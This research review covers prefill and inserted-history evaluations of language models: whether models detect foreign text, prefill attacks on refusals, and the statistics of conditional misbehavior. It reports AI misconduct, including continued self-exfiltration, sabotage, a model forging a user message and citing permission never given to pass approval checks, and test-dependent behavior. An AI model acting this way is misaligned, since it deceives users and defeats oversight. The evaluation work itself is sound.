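Opus 4.5 does well on coding transcripts and near chance on chat transcripts, while GPT-5.2 does the reverse. Letting Opus 4.5 reason first lowered its coding score to 52.2%, although reasoning had helped it in the preference test. A general ability to recognize one's own writing should work on both kinds of transcript, so the models are probably using clues that happen to differ between authors, such as transcript length or the way each author calls tools.

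Success is one such clue. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini model were more likely to claim a coding transcript as their own if the work had succeeded. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a transcript by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended with a passing test, claimed the work, and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." An evaluator who compares a model's successes with another model's failures could mistake this bias for self-recognition.

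Hidden formatting can also suggest to a model that the prefix is not its own. The tests ran in Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute. When Inspect reloaded saved transcripts by GPT-5.2, it could add a tag with encoded data to the end of each assistant message. The tag didn't appear in Inspect's transcript viewer, but the tested model received it. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own. It attributed 34% of chat transcripts to another source with the tags and 10% without them. On coding transcripts, the rate was eight points lower with the tags, but this was a difference of only four transcripts, with 47 in each group.

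### Why earlier work found so little awareness

Earlier reports described this ability as much weaker. Wang and colleagues cite a November 2025 post by Cywiński and colleagues titled *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*. In *Prefill awareness* (March 2026), Africa, Souly and colleagues found the ability inconsistent across models and datasets, shallow and rarely spontaneous. All four of them then worked with Wang on the June study, so it extends their earlier work more than it contradicts it.

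Unprompted remarks were also very rare in the June results. Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in most versions of 198 existing conversations and gave the same material to 14 models. When asked simply to continue, the models mentioned tampering less than 1% of the time. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did so in a way the researchers counted as awareness.

When asked for the probability that a given turn was inserted, several models did far better than chance. Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Given one replaced turn and one original turn, it gave the replaced turn the higher probability about 80% of the time. GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models scored below 0.5.

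In one item, the researchers replaced an assistant turn in a conversation about a Holocaust denier with an unrelated passage about a programming tool. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of an insertion at 100% when asked, but when told to continue, it replied to the rest of the conversation and ignored the passage.

In this experiment, though, the tested model didn't write the original turns either, because they came from public collections of conversations. So the scores measure how well a model detects a turn that doesn't fit the others, not whether it can identify its own text.

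A finding that models rarely notice altered text is compatible with a detection rate of 95%. The low rate may come from models that weren't asked about the text, or from older models that were asked a vaguer question. The 95% rate comes from one of the better detectors, when the question mentioned that the text might have been altered and the model had room to reason. For an evaluation that never raises the subject, the low rate at which models remark on altered text is more relevant, but a model that says nothing may still have been affected by the text not being its own.

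The newest models in these studies, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, both have successors, and Opus 4.6 appears only in the tests that insert complete turns. The rates above are therefore not a reliable guide to current models, particularly since detection differed so much between models released within months of each other.

### Comparing the text with an intention

The experiments so far can't show what happens inside a model when it says a text is not its own. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for a mechanism in Anthropic's Claude models. He prefilled a reply with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models typically said it was an accident.

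A model could reach this verdict by rereading the conversation and working out that "bread" was an unlikely reply, or by referring back to internal states from before the reply, which contain information about what it was going to write. To tell these apart, Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with the concept of bread and added it to the model's activity at points before the prefilled word, leaving the visible text unchanged. The model then tended to accept the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it.

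Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern later, while the model read the question about its intention, did not have a similar effect, so it is unlikely that the added concept just made "bread" seem more acceptable in general. Among the Claude models, the effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. The effect also peaked at a different depth in the network than in Lindsey's other tests of self-knowledge, which suggests that the model uses a separate process for this test.

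G. and Lindsey found a related process in Llama-3.1-70B. When they prefilled "Haggis is" after the request to think of a food, the model correctly reported that its opening was prefilled. They then replaced the information the model had stored while reading the request with what it stores when asked to describe haggis. They could make this swap after the reply was finished, just before the model gave its verdict. The probability of the verdict "prefilled" dropped below 0.01 for four of the five topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The reverse swap made the model report that replies it had written freely were prefilled, for all eight topics, but only if the researchers made the swap at the right moment.

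The model evidently compares its reply with the stored request when asked for a verdict. This comparison is separate from the rise in entropy that G. and Lindsey measured on foreign text. When they swapped only the internal directions that track surprise and entropy, the verdict didn't change. Swapping only the remaining directions reproduced the full effect. A prefill can therefore make a model less certain of its next words even if it would identify the prefill as its own. An evaluator who relies only on the model's answer would miss this added uncertainty.

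### What models claim after an attack

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, Lindsey's question after the models gave harmful replies. They prefilled the start of a compliant answer to 1,085 harmful requests. When the prefill changed whether a model refused, the model afterward claimed the reply as intended 25.3% of the time on average.

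The models did not necessarily recognize the other three quarters as foreign, because a model may also disown replies that were not prefilled. Nguyen and colleagues therefore subtract the rate at which a model claims prefilled replies from the rate at which it claims ordinary ones. The largest difference was 74 percentage points, for Qwen3-14B, which claimed about 87% of its ordinary replies and 13% of the prefilled ones. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters claimed both kinds at almost the same rate, or claimed the prefilled ones more often. The right answer is also somewhat ambiguous, because the evaluator wrote only the opening and the model wrote the harmful text that followed.

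Asking whether anyone had tampered with the response gave very different results. Three Qwen models almost always answered no, with or without a prefill. One of them, Qwen3-14B, had the largest difference on the question about intention. It would answer that the reply was unintended but that nobody had tampered with it.

The models' explanations suggest that the harmful content affected their claims. Most explanations from Llama models referred to their policies, most from Gemma models to a failure of their safety protocols, and most from Qwen models to the reply being unintended. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by removing an internal direction closely tied to refusal in six models. The difference in claims shrank to within 6 points of zero in all six. Removing a random direction also shrank it in some models, so the refusal direction isn't the only factor.

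With harmless prefills of the same length, the difference disappeared in the Qwen models, which suggests that they had disowned the harmful prefills because the text was harmful, not because it came from elsewhere. The difference remained in the two Gemma models, so their answers depended on more than whether the text was harmful.

Training can improve the answers without producing general awareness. In models with 8 billion parameters or more, training on the question about intention widened the difference in claims, but the effect did not carry over to the question about tampering. In most of the nine models trained, the training also made the prefill attack succeed more often, by up to 29 points in Gemma-3-27B. A model that reports prefills more accurately may therefore be more vulnerable to prefill attacks.

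### Making a prefill less conspicuous

Since style is the main clue for the Claude models, the most effective remedy so far is to match it closely. Wang and colleagues gave each model five of its own untouched responses as examples when it wrote the text to insert. These are the detection rates in percent when the text argued against the model's preference:

| Model and place of insertion | Ordinary insertion | With five examples |
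|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning | 34 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, start of the answer | 35 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier reply | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 89 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, start of the answer | 66 | 3 |

Asking one model to imitate another works less well. In the experiment with 14 models, several found imitations and paraphrases slightly more suspicious than plain replacements. An evaluator should therefore have the tested model write or reword the insertion where possible.

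The remaining work is mostly removing accidental clues. The evaluator can check the raw request for stray tags, which a transcript viewer may hide, and put partial reasoning in the real reasoning block if the model allows it. In agents' transcripts, the inserted and untouched histories should use the same tools and include similar shares of successes and failures. To estimate how well the model can still detect inserted text, the evaluator can ask it who wrote the text in a separate set of runs, with untouched text as a control. The question shouldn't come before the continuation, because it would warn the model and change the behavior under test.

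None of this removes the conflict between the inserted position and the model's own. When insertions imitated the model's style, resistance to them fell less than detection of them. In many evaluations, the evaluator can't reduce the conflict, because the test is what the model does after an opening it would not choose. If the model then returns to its usual behavior, its continuation alone doesn't show whether it suspected an insertion or just changed course.

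The low rates in the table also come from the question that allowed no reasoning. A better question raised detection of ordinary inserted reasoning from about a third to 95%, and it might also recover some of the lost detection here. Only text that the model produced in the same situation is certain to contain no signs that it came from elsewhere, but using it limits the evaluator to openings that the model writes by itself.

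## What a continuation proves about how the model behaves unaided

Safety evaluators often want to know what a model does after a bad start that it would almost never write by itself, so they place a prefix $x$ in its output and let it continue. If it continues with some behavior $B$, they may conclude that the model can do $B$, that it is inclined to do $B$, or that it would do $B$ in ordinary use. One continuation can be strong evidence of ability, but it is weaker evidence of inclination and almost no evidence of how often the model does $B$ in ordinary use, unless the evaluator also knows how often the model reaches $x$ by itself.

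### Ability and inclination

If a model completes a difficult proof after the opening "Let me try induction", it can write that proof when given that hint. The evaluator still has to rule out luck and check that the prefix didn't supply the hard part, as it often did when Cheng and colleagues gave weaker models a stronger model's reasoning. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a model that fails after one opening may succeed after another.

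A model's inclinations are what it tends to do when the situation leaves it a choice. Suppose an agent's history shows it deleting a log file to hide a mistake, and the agent then deletes another. It may be inclined to hide mistakes, or it may tend to finish whatever its context has started, in which case it would continue an honest repair just as readily. Both tendencies matter for safety, but a model with only the second wouldn't start hiding mistakes by itself.

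Anthropic faced this ambiguity with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to Wang and colleagues, the company found that once the model believed it had begun copying itself to an outside server, it would generally continue. Anthropic described this as excessive deference to a user, where the "user" was a past instance of the model. If that is right, the test measured Opus 4's trust in its own earlier turns more than any inclination to escape.

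### A rare prefix and the overall rate

For a given prompt, the overall probability of the behavior has two parts:

$$P(B)=P(x)\,P(B\mid x)+P(\text{not }x)\,P(B\mid \text{not }x)$$

A prefill test measures only $P(B\mid x)$, the probability that the model shows behavior $B$ after the prefix $x$. To estimate how often the model shows $B$ unaided, the evaluator also needs to know how often the model writes $x$ on its own and how often it shows $B$ after other openings.

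Researchers measure how surprising a token is by the negative natural logarithm of its probability, in units called nats. A token at two nats has a probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135, which isn't especially low. But a prefix of 30 such tokens has a probability of $e^{-60}$, or about $10^{-26}$. The chance that the model would write that prefix even once in a trillion conversations is about one in a hundred trillion.

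Suppose the model misbehaves in 60% of continuations from this prefix. The first part of the formula is then about $5\times10^{-27}$, so the second part determines almost all of the overall rate. That rate is 1 in 1,000 if the model misbehaves after 1 in 1,000 of its other openings, and effectively zero if it never misbehaves after them. Both figures would be the same if the 60% were 5% or 100%.

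### Many wordings of one idea

One objection to this calculation is that nobody cares about those exact 30 tokens. An evaluator who writes "I should hide this error from the user" wants to know what happens when the model has that idea, however it words it. Let $M$ be the set of all openings with the same meaning. Its probability $P(M)$ is the sum of theirs, and the rate of misbehavior after it is an average, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one:

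$$P(B\mid M)=\sum_{x\in M}\frac{P(x)}{P(M)}\,P(B\mid x)$$

The sum can be far larger than any of its terms. Suppose that at each of the 30 positions, five tokens would do equally well, each with a probability of 0.135. The evaluator's own wording then has a probability of $10^{-26}$. But the five tokens together have a probability of 0.68 per position, so the model would express the idea in about 1 run in 120,000. With seven interchangeable tokens per position, it would do so in about 1 run in 5, although the probability of the evaluator's wording is unchanged. Real sentences aren't this regular, but the example shows that the probability of one wording is a poor guide to how often the model would express the idea.

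Aranguri, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, measured how often particular wordings appear when Kimi K2.5 expresses suspicion that it is being tested. Kimi responded to the safety prompts of a benchmark called Fortress, and another language model marked the sentences in Kimi's reasoning that expressed this suspicion. Only 13.3% of those sentences began with "The user might be testing", and only 0.2% began with "This is clearly a test".

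Aranguri also shows how to compute the exact probability of a wording without waiting for the model to write it. At the end of each sentence in the reasoning, the software appends the wording and multiplies together the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. This takes one extra pass through the model. An evaluator with access to token probabilities can do the same for any prefix.

Openings that seem to share a meaning can lead to different behavior, which makes it difficult to combine wordings. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates two versions of the thought "this is a test" in the reasoning of Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it took the prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it took it as a test of its boundaries. An evaluator who inserted only one version would get a misleading figure for test suspicion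 in general. The inserted wordings need to resemble the ones the model uses and appear in roughly the same proportions.

An evaluator can roughly estimate $P(M)$ by running the model many times without a prefill and having a judge count the runs that express the idea. If none of 10,000 runs do, the true rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If the model misbehaves in 60% of the cases where it expresses the idea, the idea would then account for misbehavior in fewer than 2 in 10,000 conversations. This upper limit is useful, but a service with a billion conversations could still see up to 180,000 such cases.

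### Agents that reach odd states

Long sessions also make an odd state more likely. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of going off course at each step will do so in about 10% of sessions that last 1,000 steps. The odd state can also come from outside the model, such as when a tool returns nonsense, a user makes a false claim, or the agent takes over work that another agent has already spoiled.

Developers test these situations only to a limited extent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, lists very long sessions among the gaps in its behavioral tests. It notes that talking a model into misconduct may take many turns, and that condensing a long history to save space can further change how the model acts.

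For such cases, $P(B\mid x)$ is worth knowing even if $P(x)$ is small or unknown, because it measures how often the model recovers or makes things worse. The evaluator has to report the result as conditional, as the rate at which an agent already in this state goes on misbehaving.

### Tests that continue a misaligned history

Some safety tests are built to measure this kind of recovery. Wang and colleagues, who asked models who had written such histories, also report how the models behaved. Their test uses synthetic transcripts of AI agents doing things like sabotaging research, accessing data without permission or copying model weights to an outside server. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and an automated process revised them until Claude Sonnet 4 judged them realistic.

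In each transcript, the researchers picked a late message that contained misconduct and cut the transcript just before it. The tested model received the remaining history and the original tools, as though it had written the assistant's turns, and produced one response. The earlier turns are complete, so they aren't prefills in the strict sense, but they raise the same questions of interpretation. Claude Sonnet 4 graded whether the response continued the misconduct and whether it openly acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong. The researchers told it to judge only the new response.

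GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct about 94% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 about 92%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 76%, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku 58%. A model's release date predicted its result better than its size did. Models openly acknowledged the misconduct less often. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, about 48%, and most models were below 10%. A model can therefore do well on the main score without telling the user about the misconduct that has already happened.

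Sonnet 4.5 continued the misconduct in about a quarter of these cases, which is a serious result for an agent that inherits a compromised session. The test doesn't measure how often the model would begin such a session by itself, so this rate isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves.

Wang and colleagues list four possible explanations for the newer models' high scores: a stronger tendency to return to good behavior, a better ability to recognize misconduct, recognition that someone else wrote the history, and recognition that the situation is a test. The test is meant to measure only the first.

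They argue that a misaligned model would struggle to pass every time and still be dangerous in use. It would have to distinguish invented histories from its own, object reliably to the invented ones and never object by accident to its own misconduct. This argument is reasonable for models that can't tell the difference, but weaker for Opus 4.5, which classified 88% of these histories as not its own when asked, although that figure has no control condition for comparison. According to Wang and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues later developed a similar test of whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

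Anthropic includes inserted histories in a broader automated audit, in which an investigator model probes the tested model in about 4,100 sessions and a judge scores the behavior. One score, full-turn prefill susceptibility, covers sessions in which the investigator inserted harmful turns as if the tested model had written them. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible than Claude Opus 5 and less susceptible than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic considers the audit's scores useful mainly for comparing models, since their absolute values depend on the choice of scenarios. Some insertions also included thinking text, which Anthropic's commercial customers can't add.

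The same audit partly addresses the problem of improbable prefixes by starting some test sessions from real sessions in which a model had acted destructively or recklessly. At least one model is therefore known to have reached that state. Anthropic uses real sessions sparingly because the results can depend too much on one situation and because one model's transcript is off-policy for the next.

### The same question without an inserted history

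To learn whether a model starts misconduct by itself, an evaluator has to give it an opportunity to misbehave without supplying an example of misconduct. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes testing four models this way at the UK's AI Security Institute. Each model worked as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, on tasks such as making a model less prone to preserve itself. In many scenarios, the model to be changed was the tested model itself, which gave it a possible motive for doing the work badly.

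Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 committed no confirmed sabotage in tests that began without an inserted history of misconduct. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but human reviewers checked a subset of them and judged every one a false alarm. In a separate test that did insert such a history, Sonnet 4.5 continued the misconduct about 24% of the time. The two tests use different tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the history. It does show that the 24% would be a poor estimate of how the model behaves from an ordinary start.

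The lack of sabotage doesn't prove that the models aren't inclined to it either. Souly and colleagues note that a model might sabotage research only when confident it won't be caught, or in response to a trigger they didn't test. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 also often refused the tasks, which left them no chance to sabotage those tasks. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

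Even without a prefill, these rates don't estimate how often a behavior occurs in use. The software lets the evaluator model return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach, which it often does after a refusal or a remark about testing. Souly and colleagues therefore report separate results for the last branch of each conversation, for any branch and for the average over branches. The chance that a behavior appears at least once in ten attempts may be much higher than the chance that it appears in a single attempt.

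Monitoring real work comes closer to measuring how often a model does something unaided. In Anthropic's internal monitoring, Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, the user had only told the model to "post" a code review. When a second agent refused to post it without direct orders from the user, Fable 5.1 started another agent with a message written as if it came from the user. In another case, it passed an approval check for a deletion by quoting permission that the user had never written.

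Nobody had given these models an opening that pointed toward misconduct, so the cases are better evidence of inclination than a continuation would be. The rate is still a limited estimate, because the monitored traffic included test transcripts as well as ordinary work, and automated monitoring counts only the cases it detects. Anthropic's staff may also use the model differently from its customers.

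One model can be more susceptible to inserted text than another yet misbehave less on its own initiative, so a developer who measured only one of these could reach the wrong conclusion about the other. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 engaged in less risky behavior on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly more susceptible to prefills.

### Prefills that suggest where to look

Using a prefill is easier to justify when the evaluator treats its output only as a lead and then checks that lead without the prefill. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, used this approach to find out which topics a model refuses to discuss. An outsider can't easily list every question to test, because the developer may have trained the model to avoid topics that nobody thought to ask about.

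The program asks the model about a sensitive topic and starts the model's answer with the opening of a list of forbidden topics. The model completes the list, and the program keeps the first ten items and discards duplicates. For each remaining item, the program has the model write six requests for help on that topic, then submits them in the ordinary way. A topic counts as refused if the model refuses at least half the time, either to write the requests or to answer them. The program then uses each refused topic as the starting point for another list.

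The improbable opening does no harm here because the final measurement doesn't include it. A model might name gardening as forbidden only because it is continuing a list, but it would then answer questions about gardening and the program would drop the topic. Rager and colleagues recommend such independent checks because a prefill can introduce the evaluator's own biases.

One test of the method used Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose published training data cover 36 kinds of request that it should refuse. The method found 83% of them within 1,000 prompts. Asking the model directly what it avoids found 77% with fewer prompts, so the prefill added little. The prefill mattered more for a 70-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model, where the prefilled lists led to refused topics that direct questions hadn't revealed. These topics, such as protests and human rights, are politically sensitive in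 China.

The ordinary requests also exposed a problem in a model that Perplexity, an AI search company, had altered to remove this censorship. A compressed version refused questions on ten politically sensitive topic groups, while the full-precision version answered questions on all ten. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service had been running the compressed version, and the company fixed the problem in April 2025. Because the final check used no prefill, users could have received the same refusals.

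The check uses only six requests, so a model that refuses 30% of requests on a topic would reach the program's threshold about a quarter of the time by chance. The method can also miss topics, and it doesn't show whether the developer intended a refusal or the model learned it by accident.

Rager and colleagues also found that a prefix that often precedes a behavior may not produce it when forced. In a sample of the DeepSeek model's responses, half of them refusals, the reasoning block was empty in 96% of the refusals, and 60% of the responses with an empty block were refusals. But when they forced an empty block on 100 harmless questions that the model normally answered, it refused only three. The empty block mostly accompanied prompts that the model was likely to refuse anyway. The formula for $P(B)$ holds for one prompt at a time, and a rate observed after $x$ on some prompts may not apply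 to others.

Prefills can also weaken refusals directly, as earlier work reviewed by Wang and colleagues found in many open-weight models.

### Reasoning edited to mention a test

Evaluators also edit reasoning to learn whether models behave better because they suspect a test, with mixed results so far. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted such suspicions into the reasoning of open-weight models and also compared runs in which they arose naturally. Both methods showed only a limited effect on benchmark behavior. But Aranguri cites work with Bloom at Goodfire in which sentences about being tested made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on Fortress. That result concerns one model on one benchmark, so both findings can be right.

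The inserted sentence's contribution to the model's unaided behavior depends on both the size of its effect and how often the model writes something equivalent on its own. Suppose the sentence raises refusals by 20 percentage points. It would then add about two points to the measured refusal rate if the model writes an equivalent in 10% of test runs, and 16 points if the model does so in 80%.

This estimate covers only suspicion that the model puts into words. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use type hints, optional labels in Python code, more often in situations that look like tests. They then resampled the reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in test-like situations, and a smaller one 65 points more often. The result shows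 that a behavior can persist after the words that seemed to explain it are removed, but not how common such behavior is, because the researchers deliberately trained the models to behave this way.

Aranguri found that the probability of Kimi writing "The user might be testing" depended far more on the prompt than on whether a particular run voiced any suspicion. This suggests that the prompt may create the suspicion, in which case an evaluator who deletes the sentence has not removed what caused it.

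Suspicion of this kind may be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, quotes Anthropic's figures for its newer Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model then scored it. In 43% of transcripts, the judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how large the influence was or whether it made the behavior better or worse.

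### Errors in each direction

Most of these errors push the estimate of a model's tendency in a predictable direction, but some can push it either way:

| Effect on the estimate | Error | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Overstates | Taking the rate after a rare prefix for the rate in use | No prefill |
| Overstates | Taking the copying of a pattern for an inclination | Neutral prefill of equal length |
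| Overstates | Crediting the model with the evaluator's words | Prefix left out of scoring |
| Understates | Overlooking that the model behaved well because it recognized foreign text | The model's own text |
| Understates | Judging how often an idea occurs by one wording | Probability of several wordings |
| Either | Ignoring the effects of unfamiliar text on later predictions | Neutral prefill and the model's own text |
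| Either | Banning the end token | Stopping allowed |

Unfamiliar text can make misconduct more or less common because it makes a model's next words less predictable. A model that nearly always behaves well may misbehave more often, and one that reliably continues misconduct may do so less consistently. Banning the end token also gives the model more room both to misbehave and to correct itself.

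The effect of a model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to predict. Suspicion usually leads an evaluator to underestimate misbehavior, because a model may behave better when it expects someone to check. But a model that takes the prompt as a test of obedience may comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. None of the controls in the table removes this uncertainty, because the situation can still look like a test even when the model wrote the text itself.

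### Running the controls

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent a prefix in which it begins to hide a failed software test, and the agent goes on hiding the failure in 60% of runs. These invented results show how three models with that same score could differ, in percent:

| What the model continues from | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prefill | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neutral prefill of equal length | 0.1 | 45 | 0.1 |
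| Evaluator's start on hiding the failure | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| The model's own start on hiding it | 58 | 59 | 4 |

Without a prefill, all three models hide the failure in 1 run in 1,000, which is the best available estimate for ordinary use on this task. Model A continues the concealment whether it or the evaluator started it, so it recovers badly from its own lapses. Model B hides the failure nearly as often after a neutral prefill, so most of its 60% concealment rate comes from having any text inserted. Model C usually corrects itself when it has started to hide something, so results with the evaluator's prefix greatly overstate how often it would continue a concealment it began itself.

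The neutral prefill should match the test prefix in everything except the behavior under study. For this example, it could be a passage of the same length, position and style in which the agent starts investigating the failed test without deciding what to report. An unrelated passage would be a poor choice because many models have trouble leaving an irrelevant line of thought. If the test also includes an instruction, the evaluator can run each prefill with and without it, as in the experiments on structure.

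The control that uses the model's own text requires the most runs. If a model starts to hide the failure in 1 run in 500, collecting 100 examples takes about 50,000 runs. The evaluator has to keep every run in which the concealment begins, including those in which the model then corrects itself. Keeping only the runs that end in concealment would favor openings after which the model tends to keep concealing, and would inflate the measured rate. For serious misconduct, an evaluator may have to settle for milder examples or a close imitation of the model's style.

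An easier way to check the procedure is to cut ordinary runs by the same model at a fixed point and let the model finish them again. The rate of misbehavior should then match the rate without a prefill, apart from sampling error. A clear difference suggests a fault in the procedure, such as a wrong marker or a stray tag.

The model should be free to stop in every condition, and a run in which it stops without misbehaving counts as a run without $B$. If the evaluator also wants to know what the model writes when it can't stop, they should report those runs separately.

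Telling the grader not to score the prefix is not enough if the grader can still read it. A language model grader that has read ten messages of misconduct may judge an ambiguous eleventh more harshly. The evaluator can test for this by giving the grader the same history followed by plainly harmless responses. If the grader marks any of them as misconduct, the history is affecting its judgment.

Finally, the evaluator should report the probability of the exact prefix and an estimate of how often the model expresses the same idea unaided. For the 30-token prefix in the earlier calculation, a full report might read: "The prefix had a probability of about $10^{-26}$, and the model expressed the same idea in none of 10,000 unaided runs. The model misbehaved in 60% of runs after this prefix, compared with 0.1% after a neutral prefix of the same length."
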